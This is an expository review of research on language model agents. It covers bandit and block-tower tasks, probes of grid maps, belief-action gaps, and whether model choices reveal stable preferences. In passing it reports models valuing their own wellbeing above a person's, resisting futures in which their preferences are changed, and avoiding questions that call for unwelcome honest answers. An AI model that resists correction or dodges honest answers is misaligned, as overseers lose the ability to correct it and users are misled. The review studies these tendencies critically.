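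If Anna and Ben were neural networks, an experimenter could try to change the probability directly. She would look for an inner state that rises and falls with the forecast, set it to the value it takes when the forecast is 90 per cent, and see how much each network would risk. To be confident that she had changed only a belief, she would also check that the networks' valuations of money in the rain and in the dry had stayed the same. But she might find only one relevant state, which holds the combined odds of 3:2 and changes in the same way whether she alters the forecast or the price of taxis. A realist would then say that the network has no separate belief about rain, while an interpretationist could keep using Anna's description or Ben's, whichever was more convenient.

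## Whether understanding leads to action in language model agents

To show that an agent understood its situation but failed to act on it, a researcher needs a measure of understanding that is independent of the act. Four studies of language models have tried different measures: a calculation that the model writes out before it acts, its performance on the separate parts of a task, a map decoded from its activations, and such a map combined with an estimate of the agent's values. If the act doesn't match the measured understanding, the agent may have failed to use what it understood, or the researcher may have misjudged what the agent understood or wanted.

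### Working out the best button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was in a room with coloured buttons. Each button gave random rewards with its own fixed average, and the model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem. A player who always presses the best button so far may never find a better one, but testing the others wastes presses on any that are bad.

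A standard solution is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of this button. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. It is infinite for a button the player has never pressed, so the algorithm starts by pressing every button once.

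The researchers instructed Gemma2 27B, a model from Google, to write down this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran it on 64 sets of buttons and counted a calculation as correct if it put the right button on top. An action was *optimal* if it pressed the button with the highest score. It was *greedy* if it pressed the best of the buttons the model had already tried, when some other button had the highest score. In the conference version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) give these percentages of all actions:

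| | Greedy | Optimal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The first row adds up to about 90 per cent, although the paper's text gives the share of correct calculations as 87 per cent and an appendix to the 2025 version gives it as 89. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the best button only about a quarter of the time and made a greedy choice in 64 per cent of cases. Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

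Under these definitions, an action can count as greedy only while at least one button is untried. Once the model has tried every button, the best of those it has tried is the best of all, and pressing it counts as optimal. Untried buttons have infinite scores, and the calculation is correct as long as it gives them those scores. So each time the model acted greedily, it had worked out that an untried button should come next but pressed one it had already tried.

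The paper prints one such response. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and gave blue a score of 1.17 and green a score of 1.47. It wrote that the other buttons had infinite scores and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green. The model had the right information and acted on its ranking, but the ranking was wrong. If most of the greedy choices are like this one, the failure usually occurs between understanding and preference rather than between preference and action.

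Another result from the same study is evidence against a general inability to act on knowledge. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried only about 65 per cent of them in 50 presses, and hardly any new ones after the first ten presses. But when the researchers made it press every button once at the start, it did almost as well as UCB, so it could act on rewards it had already seen. Its failure to try untested buttons might just reflect a preference for familiar rewards that the instruction to follow UCB did not override.

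Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 by reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning and choices that had led to higher rewards. After training, both models came closer to the best possible reward, and the 2B model tried 12 per cent more of the buttons. Giving it an extra reward of 1 for each new button during training increased the share it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. These results show that training makes the models explore more. The researchers say that it also narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the untrained 27B model.

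When trained to imitate UCB directly, the 2B model came close to UCB's performance whether or not its training examples included the written calculations. So in a task this simple, a model can learn to act well without writing out the knowledge that is supposed to guide it.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

A model can also fall short by doing each part of a task less carefully than it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent uses the capabilities it has in order to reach a given goal. If π is the agent's policy, *c* its level of capability and *R* its total reward on a task, then

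GD(π, *c*, *R*) = (E[*R*_π] − E[*R*_random]) / (E[*R*_best(*c*)] − E[*R*_random])

The subscript "random" stands for an agent that acts at random, and "best(*c*)" for the best policy available to an agent with these capabilities. An agent that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if they are poor. The mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example, which goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, scores well below the maximum on the measure they proposed, but it scores 1 here if it goes wrong only because it can't see the cheese any better.

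It is hard to find out what the agent could have done, so Everitt and colleagues use tasks that they can split into parts. All the tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so a careful builder measures each block several times and takes the average.

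The researchers first give the model a single block and ask only for its height, and they record the model's errors. Then they simulate a builder who measures that well:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the tower tasks.
2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from those the model made when it was only measuring.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and record their true combined height.

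The average height over 10,000 simulations is the height the model could reach if it fully used its ability to measure. Suppose a tower is built from two of three blocks. Choosing at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and choosing perfectly gives 16.25. If the simulated builder averages 16.2 centimetres and the model averages 15.9, the model's goal-directedness is (15.9 − 15)/(16.2 − 15) = 0.75.

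In a second task, the model is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. This requires the separate abilities of thinking of arrangements, evaluating an arrangement, and picking the best one. In a third task, the model also has to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and the program sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the heights.

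Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several made full use of their abilities in the second task, but none clearly did so in the tasks that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than the other models when it also had to plan the tower. The researchers found that longer inputs didn't explain the drop in measuring.

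On the first task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

This looks like a real shortfall, but the score doesn't show where it arises. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with this second goal could decide that another measurement wasn't worth the delay. Its actions would then follow its preferences perfectly, but those preferences would differ from the ones the task called for.

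The method also assumes that a model tries harder on the small parts than on the whole. If it is just as careless when asked for a single height, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. The model must also understand how the parts fit together, or a low score may reflect poor planning. In three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

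The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which supports the measure. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway and the model could rebuild it or give up. The scores are out of date, because Everitt and colleagues queried the models in March and April 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them. The researchers also left out models trained to reason at length, because these kept inventing the environment's replies.

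### Moves that fit the agent's own map

When a model measures a block once and builds a poor tower, the evidence that it can measure comes from another task. In a grid, researchers can try to read the agent's understanding at the moment it moves. Arghal and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b in open grids and mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15. They took the model's activations just before it began to reason and trained a probe to predict, for any pair of coordinates, whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Applying the probe to every cell produced a complete map.

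The maps were blurred. A small neural network used as a probe labelled around 70 per cent of cells correctly, while a linear probe labelled 39.1 per cent correctly where the network did best. The network often marked several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the actual goal. The network did worse on walls.

The researchers then worked out the best moves twice, on the true grid and on the decoded map, and compared the agent's moves with both. The last column gives the share of the agent's wrong moves that would have been right on its decoded map:

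| Wall density | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | none to explain |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded map, and 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves were consistent with it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the agent's failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, an observer who judged the agent by its moves alone would often mistake a faulty picture of the grid for a lack of goal-directedness.

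The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages. At every density but one, the agent's moves fitted the true grid better than the map that was supposed to guide them, so the agent must have had information that the probe missed. The grid stays in the model's input, where the model can consult it again while it reasons, whereas the probe uses only the activations of three tokens from before the reasoning starts. Some wrong moves will also be optimal on a wrong map by chance. For example, if the map places the goal diagonally across open floor, two of the four moves are optimal on that map.

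Arghal and colleagues also tried accepting any of the probe's three, five or ten most likely positions for the agent and the goal. The agent's moves then counted as optimal more often than they did on the true grid. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent plans under uncertainty about where things are. But accepting more positions can only make more moves count as optimal, so the rate would have risen even if the agent didn't use the extra positions.

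After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. A second probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves together. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent after. For stretches of five moves or more, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning, though it got all five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. As the model gets closer to acting, its activations seem to carry less information about the layout of the grid and more about the next step.

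### Splitting regret in two

Okcu and colleagues use the whole probability distribution over states and also estimate the agent's values. Their central quantity is *regret*, the value the agent loses by not taking the best action. Unlike counting moves as right or wrong on the most likely map, this method accounts for how sure the agent was and how much each move mattered.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the door being locked and 0.3 to it being open. The best action is to fetch the key if the door is locked, and to go straight there if it is open.

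| Action | Locked (0.7) | Open (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Go to the door | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Find out first, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent goes to the door. An agent that knew the state of the door would get 1, so the expected regret is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Of this, 0.3 is the value of knowing the state, because even the best choice under the agent's uncertainty, fetching the key, is worth only 0.7. The other 0.4 comes from the agent's failure to act on its beliefs. It is the difference in value between fetching the key and going to the door, which Okcu and colleagues call the *belief-action gap*. If the agent had fetched the key, its regret would have been 0.3 and its gap 0.

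In general, write *g*(*s*, *a*) for the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and E for the average over the agent's beliefs about *s*. Then

gap = max_b E[*g*(*s*, *b*)] − E[*g*(*s*, *a*)]

value of knowing the state = E[max_b *g*(*s*, *b*)] − max_b E[*g*(*s*, *b*)]

where *a* is the action the agent took and *b* ranges over all its options. When the two are added, the middle term cancels and the regret is left.

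The researchers applied this to 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in their 9 × 9 grid. They estimated the agent's beliefs with three probes, one each for its position, the key and the door. The entropy of a belief measures how spread out it is over the possible states. To estimate the agent's values, they assumed that each state's value is a weighted sum of the activations associated with that state, and that the agent maximizes value with slight randomness, like the imaginary agents that MacDermott and colleagues use. They then chose the weights that best predicted what the agent did, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. They did this twice, once for the moves the model made when it had to answer without reasoning and once for the moves it made after reasoning.

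| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap shrank by over 40 per cent, while the value of knowing the state went up. The decoded picture of the grid became less precise, as in the study by Arghal and colleagues. The position probe's top prediction was within one step of the right cell in 95.5 per cent of test states before reasoning and in 60.8 per cent after. If these estimates are right, reasoning helped the agent by making its moves more consistent with its beliefs and values, not by giving it more precise information about where it was.

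### How much of the gap is estimation error

The estimate of the agent's values is the weakest part of this analysis. On held-out states, the fitted value model predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves before it reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, the agent chose some moves much more often than others, so always guessing the most common move would do better than 25 per cent, and perhaps better than 29.2 per cent.

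The value model's accuracy matters because the gap counts an action as inconsistent whenever the model ranks another action higher. Suppose an agent heads for the key because it wants to open the door, but the value model wrongly ranks the cell above it first. The agent is acting as its beliefs and values require, yet its measured gap is positive. An observer can't fully determine an agent's values from its choices alone, but a model that mispredicts more than half of those choices is a poor guide even to how the agent ranks its options.

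The drop in the gap could have the same source. Okcu and colleagues fitted one value model to the agent's own moves before reasoning and another to its moves after reasoning. The gap tends to be smaller when a value model fits the moves better, and the second model fits better than the first. So the gap might have shrunk because the agent became more consistent, or because its values became easier to estimate. A difference in scale between the two models can't fully explain the drop, because it would have moved the gap and the value of knowing the state in the same direction.

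As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of value model on the moves of a perfect planner. In a separate test with a grid of four rooms, replacing the agent's moves with optimal ones raised the accuracy from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. They infer that the activations contain a clearer ordering of the moves than the agent's behaviour shows. This would be a case of understanding that doesn't reach action. But a perfect planner is also much easier to model, because it always moves towards the next target, while the language model samples its text at random and may do different things in the same state.

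Another reason to distrust the 45.2 per cent figure is that, when Okcu and colleagues interrupted the agent's reasoning, the move it favoured at that point was optimal 76.7 per cent of the time. Ranking moves by their distance to the next target would therefore probably predict its behaviour better than the fitted values do, unless most steps offer two equally good moves. If this simple description of the agent's preferences does fit better, much of the measured gap is likely to be error.

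The model's beliefs are also uncertain. In 15 states, the researchers asked the model in words whether each neighbouring cell was a wall, and it was right every time. Probes on the activations from the original decisions were right about the cell on the left in only 73.3 per cent of cases. Neither result establishes what the model knew when it moved, because the model may have worked out the answers only when asked, and the probes may have missed something. In the 2,465 decisions where all the probes gave the right answer, the gap shrinks from 0.514 to 0.288 but doesn't disappear. Errors in the probes' first guesses therefore can't explain the remaining gap, but errors in the values still could.

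The three collisions in which the model correctly reported the wall are better evidence than the averages that understanding can fail to lead to action, because they don't depend on estimated values or probes. This holds only if the model preferred to move, and three cases are a small sample.

### When the choice settles

To see how a choice forms, Okcu and colleagues stopped the model at up to 80 points in its reasoning, forced it to name a move, and recorded the probability of each possible move. Over 1,276 decisions, the probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. They define the *commitment point* as the first point after which the favoured move no longer changes. This point typically came about halfway through the reasoning, after the favoured move had changed an average of six times.

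In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence in which the model announced its choice. The favoured move had almost always settled before that sentence, typically 523 tokens earlier, so treating the announcement as the moment of decision would place the decision much too late. However, the commitment point can be identified only in hindsight, because even when the favoured move had a probability above 0.9, it still changed later in 8.9 per cent of cases. A probability that high therefore doesn't by itself mean that the agent had stopped considering alternatives.

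When the agent changed its favoured move, its answers about the grid rarely changed too, although one would expect them to if its changes of mind came from corrections to its map. At each sentence in 46 decisions, the researchers asked the agent whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Across 682 changes of favoured move, the correctness of any of these answers changed only 14 times. In 161 of the 682 changes, the agent went from a good move to a bad one, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct throughout.

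This is good evidence that the changes didn't come from misreading a nearby wall. But understanding also includes knowing what each move would lead to, and none of the six questions covers the route. An agent that suddenly decided the upper corridor was a dead end would switch to a bad move and still describe its four neighbouring cells correctly. The full list of questions doesn't cover this either, since it extends only one move ahead.

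The model's answers about the grid did give some information about what it would do next. Okcu and colleagues built a predictor to warn when the model's favoured move was about to change from a good one to a bad one. Using only the model's behaviour, the predictor scored 0.273, compared with 0.066 expected from random warnings. Adding the model's answers raised the score to 0.334. Something in the reported beliefs, such as growing uncertainty, seems to go with later mistakes even when the answers remain correct.

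### Changing the text and changing the activations

The evidence so far is correlational. To test what changes the agent's choice, Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. The model mostly followed the borrowed reasoning, giving the move from that decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and the move originally chosen for the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its move in only 5.8 per cent of cases.

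A single sentence could be enough. The researchers added a remark that rechecking the grid had shown the model's second choice to be the correct move.

| Probability of the eventual move before the remark | Switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 and above | 62.5% |

A similar sentence that named no move changed the favourite in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the choice by altering the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Adding a direction associated with the desired move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, as often as adding a random direction of the same length. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

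They had chosen this place because a probe there could measure how decided the model was. They conclude that information can be easy to read from a network but of little use for controlling what the network does. Arghal and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They replaced activations with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved, and the agent's choices changed only when they made the replacement in every layer at once.

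The comparison with the text is uneven, though. The probe read how decided the model was rather than which move it favoured, so there was no strong reason to expect good control over the move at that spot. The edits also left the rest of the reasoning untouched, so the model can look back at the unedited tokens in a typical 1,480-token trace and recover its original choice. The researchers had no direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't check that their method would detect control if it existed. They accept that the activations they edited may still matter to the choice.

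It is also hard to tell which part of the agent accounts for the success with the text. Reasoning borrowed from another point in the same maze describes the agent as standing somewhere else, so it may have changed the model's belief about its own position. The remark about the correct move could have informed the model about the grid, changed how it ranked the moves, or given it a word to repeat. A remark that reported a wall without naming a move would be a cleaner test of understanding, provided the researchers also checked that the model's goal had stayed the same.

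## Whether a language model's choices reveal preferences

An agent's moves in a grid depend on its map of the grid as well as its preferences, so many researchers study a language model's preferences by making it choose between two described outcomes.

Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is anything more than a pattern of choices, but on either view the choices have to form a pattern. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, it should pick the kayak whichever option comes first and however the question is worded. If it also prefers the horse to ten dollars, it should prefer the kayak to ten dollars, a requirement called *transitivity*. Different ways of asking should also agree, so a model that picks the kayak over the horse should also rate it higher.

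### From choices to a scale

Because a language model samples its answers, it may pick the kayak only some of the time, so researchers fit a scale that allows for noise. In the *Bradley-Terry model*, each outcome *i* has a score θᵢ, and

P(*i* over *j*) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Suppose the model picks the kayak over the horse at odds of 2 to 1, and the horse over ten dollars at 3 to 1. On a log-odds scale with the money at 0, the horse scores ln 3 = 1.10 and the kayak ln 6 = 1.79. These scores imply that the model will pick the kayak over the money at 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent of the time. All three choices fit on one scale if it does, but no set of scores can fit them if it usually takes the money.

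The *Thurstone model* treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the horse has a mean of 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.32, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the model picks the kayak 84 per cent of the time.

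### What Utility Engineering found

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, usually ten times, and concentrated on pairs of outcomes whose fitted utilities were close.

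Larger models chose more decisively and consistently. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of random triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model chose *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

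Some of the values were disturbing. To compare the lives of people from different countries, the researchers fitted a curve for each country,

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and worked out how many lives from one country had the same utility as one from another. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed.

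The exchange rates exaggerate the differences in utility behind them. If two countries have the same *a*, the rate between them is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. With Δ*b* = 0.5, the rate is 2.7 if *a* is 0.5 but 12 if *a* is 0.2. So a rate of ten to one may mean that the model's utility depends strongly on nationality, or that it depends very weakly on how many people live.

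Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on the form of the question. The utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, and when the questions were reworded, contained typing errors, used different labels for the options or followed a long software task. But every version forced the model to pick one of two outcomes.

### Letting the model decline to choose

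In *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), GPT-4o compared lives from 11 of the same countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings instead of computing exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication. They conclude that a model's answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is asked.

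The result undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a firm ranking of nationalities. However, random picks in the forced choices would not have produced a ranking, so something must break the ties in a regular way. The neutral answers are also open to doubt, because a model playing a helpful assistant would probably say that all lives count equally whatever else influenced its choices. One could test this by asking it to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, with the neutral option still available. A model that valued the lives equally would save the ten, so an answer of "no preference" would look like a stock response.

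Smaller changes in format also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave models questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to give reasons before they rated cover letters significantly changed their ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

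The order of the options can also affect a model's choice. When two outcomes were close in utility, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome had that label. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when forced to choose. Their evidence is that the utilities predict new choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders, so that always answering "A" counts as an even split between the two outcomes.

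But averaging over both orders would also help if position merely hid a weak preference. Suppose the kayak scores 0.2 higher than the horse on the Bradley-Terry scale, and being listed first adds 4. The model will pick the kayak 98.5 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 2.2 per cent when it is listed second. The average is barely above 50 per cent, although it would be 55 without the effect of position. A model that always answers "A" may therefore still have a preference, but any such preference is too weak to overcome the effect of position.

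### One ordering or several

If a model's choices all come from one ranking plus the same amount of noise for every item, and it usually picks A over B and B over C, it should pick A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this prediction on seven models with four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which American city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. The last set came from the Moral Machine, a collection of such dilemmas.

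In nearly every case, the language models broke the rule by more than a single ranking with equal noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. This doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that version lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 15, while B and C have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5. Thurstone's model then predicts that A will be chosen over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 84 per cent, but A over C only 69 per cent, which breaks the rule even though there is only one ranking.

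Cycles are stronger evidence, because in Thurstone's model the option with the higher mean is always chosen more often, so the more frequent choices cannot form a cycle. gpt-oss-20b, the model in the grid studies, produced one. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues explain such cycles by comparing the model to a group of voters. If a third of the voters rank A > B > C, a third B > C > A and a third C > A > B, then each voter is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Their statistical model supposes that a language model has several orderings and draws one of them for each comparison:

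P(*i* over *j*) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) · BTₖ(*i* over *j*)]

Here πₖ is the chance of drawing ordering *k*, αₖ is the chance of then choosing at random, and BTₖ is the Bradley-Terry probability under that ordering. They allowed up to five orderings, fitted the model to four fifths of the pairs at a time, and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and the half-lives.

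One ordering was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the Moral Machine, and it favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The largest group of human answers, 59 per cent, followed a similar ordering, while another 26 per cent tended to spare doctors and executives instead. Describing Gemma 3 12B's choices took about two orderings, neither of which matched these human patterns. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took almost five, but in tests on artificial data, the method recovered the true orderings less well when there were five.

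Some models' answers to the factual questions also took several orderings to fit. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Denver's population isn't a matter of preference, so Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. The fit alone can't show whether the moral orderings are different systems of value or more confusion. It also can't show that an ordering lasts beyond a single answer, because the statistical model draws an ordering again for every comparison.

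### Preferring larger numbers

Even perfectly stable and transitive choices may have little to do with what a model values. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or the names of two fictional cities. For each type of item, they presented 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. They then examined 29 features of the items, such as length and sound.

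All five models preferred the larger number, which won 70 to 79 per cent of comparisons. They also preferred baby names that were popular in 2020 to those popular in 1960, and four of the five clearly favoured names that began with a vowel. The evidence is weaker for the preference in the paper's title, which is for names with soft sounds like those in the nonsense word "bouba". Softer names won 53 to 62 per cent of comparisons, but they also won 58 per cent in one of the three random rankings that Blumer and colleagues made as a check.

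A model that always picked the larger number would pass every test of transitivity, and a utility scale would fit its choices perfectly. But it might do nothing to obtain a larger number outside such questions. A model's pattern of choices may also depend on how the researcher words the questions. Small changes in wording strengthened or weakened the influence of particular features, often for no obvious reason.

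### What a model says and what it picks

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared language models' stated preferences with the preferences their choices revealed. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios in which the model had to choose. If a model endorses a principle in all ten paraphrases of the general question but follows it in only 63 per cent of the scenarios, its deviation is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

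Some of these deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 said that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it made a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but it refused to swerve into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a deviation because they take the model's general answer as endorsing a utilitarian principle, although the question was only about sacrificing one life. Another general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, and the answer to that doesn't show what the model itself would choose.

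When GPT-4.1 played a man named Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over a richer one. When it played Kate, whose looks and income were the same as Peter's, it chose the richer man. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention her sex, the only thing that had changed. Gu and colleagues think that the model infers a guiding principle from the context of each scenario, and that the principle it applies can differ from the one it states. An equally good explanation is that the model was predicting what people like Peter and Kate would typically do.

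*Mind the Gap* (2026) shows that the size of the gap also depends on which answers models are allowed to give. Allowing neutral answers to general questions filters out weak preferences, and the remaining preferences agree much better with the models' forced choices in concrete scenarios. But when the scenarios also allow neutral answers, many models keep answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation drops to about zero or below.

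### Choosing a task and then doing it

In Gu and colleagues' scenarios, the model's choice had no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

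Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion, but the models could also have been choosing based on how many mistakes they expected to make. Unlike a list of metaphors, a list of conversions from Fahrenheit to Celsius can contain mistakes. With a 1 per cent chance of error on each conversion, a model would get all 80 right 45 per cent of the time, but all 160 right only 20 per cent of the time. A model that wanted to avoid mistakes would choose the shorter list even if it didn't mind tedium.

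In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would reject such a question in an estimated 86 per cent of comparisons with an otherwise similar one. Nearly all the models most preferred a set of "leisure" questions, which the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text that models produce when free to write anything. But this was the only artificial category of the ten, and the models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have been responding partly to the style.

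More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for choices between outcomes. For choices between professional tasks, the trend became too weak to distinguish from chance once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in one position. Wang and colleagues reply that cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. Even so, that trend may show only that more capable models are less influenced by position, not that their values are more orderly.

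### No preference, or several

When a model's choices change with the question, one explanation is that it has no preference and makes up an answer each time. Another is that it has several preferences and acts on a different one depending on the context. People do the latter too. Thoma gives the example of a coffee drinker who has tea before important meetings, which isn't inconsistent.

An interpreter can explain almost any set of choices by adding preferences, so supporters of the second explanation need to say in advance which contexts select which preference, and then predict choices the model hasn't yet made. Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

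| Experiment | If there is no preference | If context selects among several |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording but not the meaning | Choices shift in ways nobody can predict | Choices stay the same |
| Change the role or the situation | Choices remain erratic within each role | Choices are transitive within each role and differ between roles |
| Allow neutral answers | The model uses them even after one option improves | The model uses them for close pairs and stops when one option improves |
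| Pose two different dilemmas in one conversation | The answers are unrelated | Sparing a child over an executive predicts sparing a pregnant woman over a doctor |

Gu and colleagues warn that a model often produces answers consistent with its earlier ones in the same conversation. The two dilemmas in the last experiment therefore have to be different enough that the model can't just copy its first answer.

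The evidence supports different explanations for different choices. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities disappeared when it could give a neutral answer, which suggests that it had at most a weak preference. The choices between questions are stronger evidence of preferences, because the 20 models ranked the categories similarly, with a typical rank correlation of 0.79 between two models. This agreement doesn't show that the preferences affect anything else the models do, though. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as incentives to improve their performance and found no reliable effect.

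## Whether an inner evaluation drives those preferences

A language model could choose between two tasks without evaluating either, perhaps by comparing them directly. To find out whether it evaluates them, researchers have to look inside the model and tell evaluations from descriptions. A state that represents an ice cream as cold is descriptive, while one that represents it as good is evaluative. The two are easy to confuse. If a model prefers maths problems to requests for malware, a probe that detects only the topic will predict its choices quite well.

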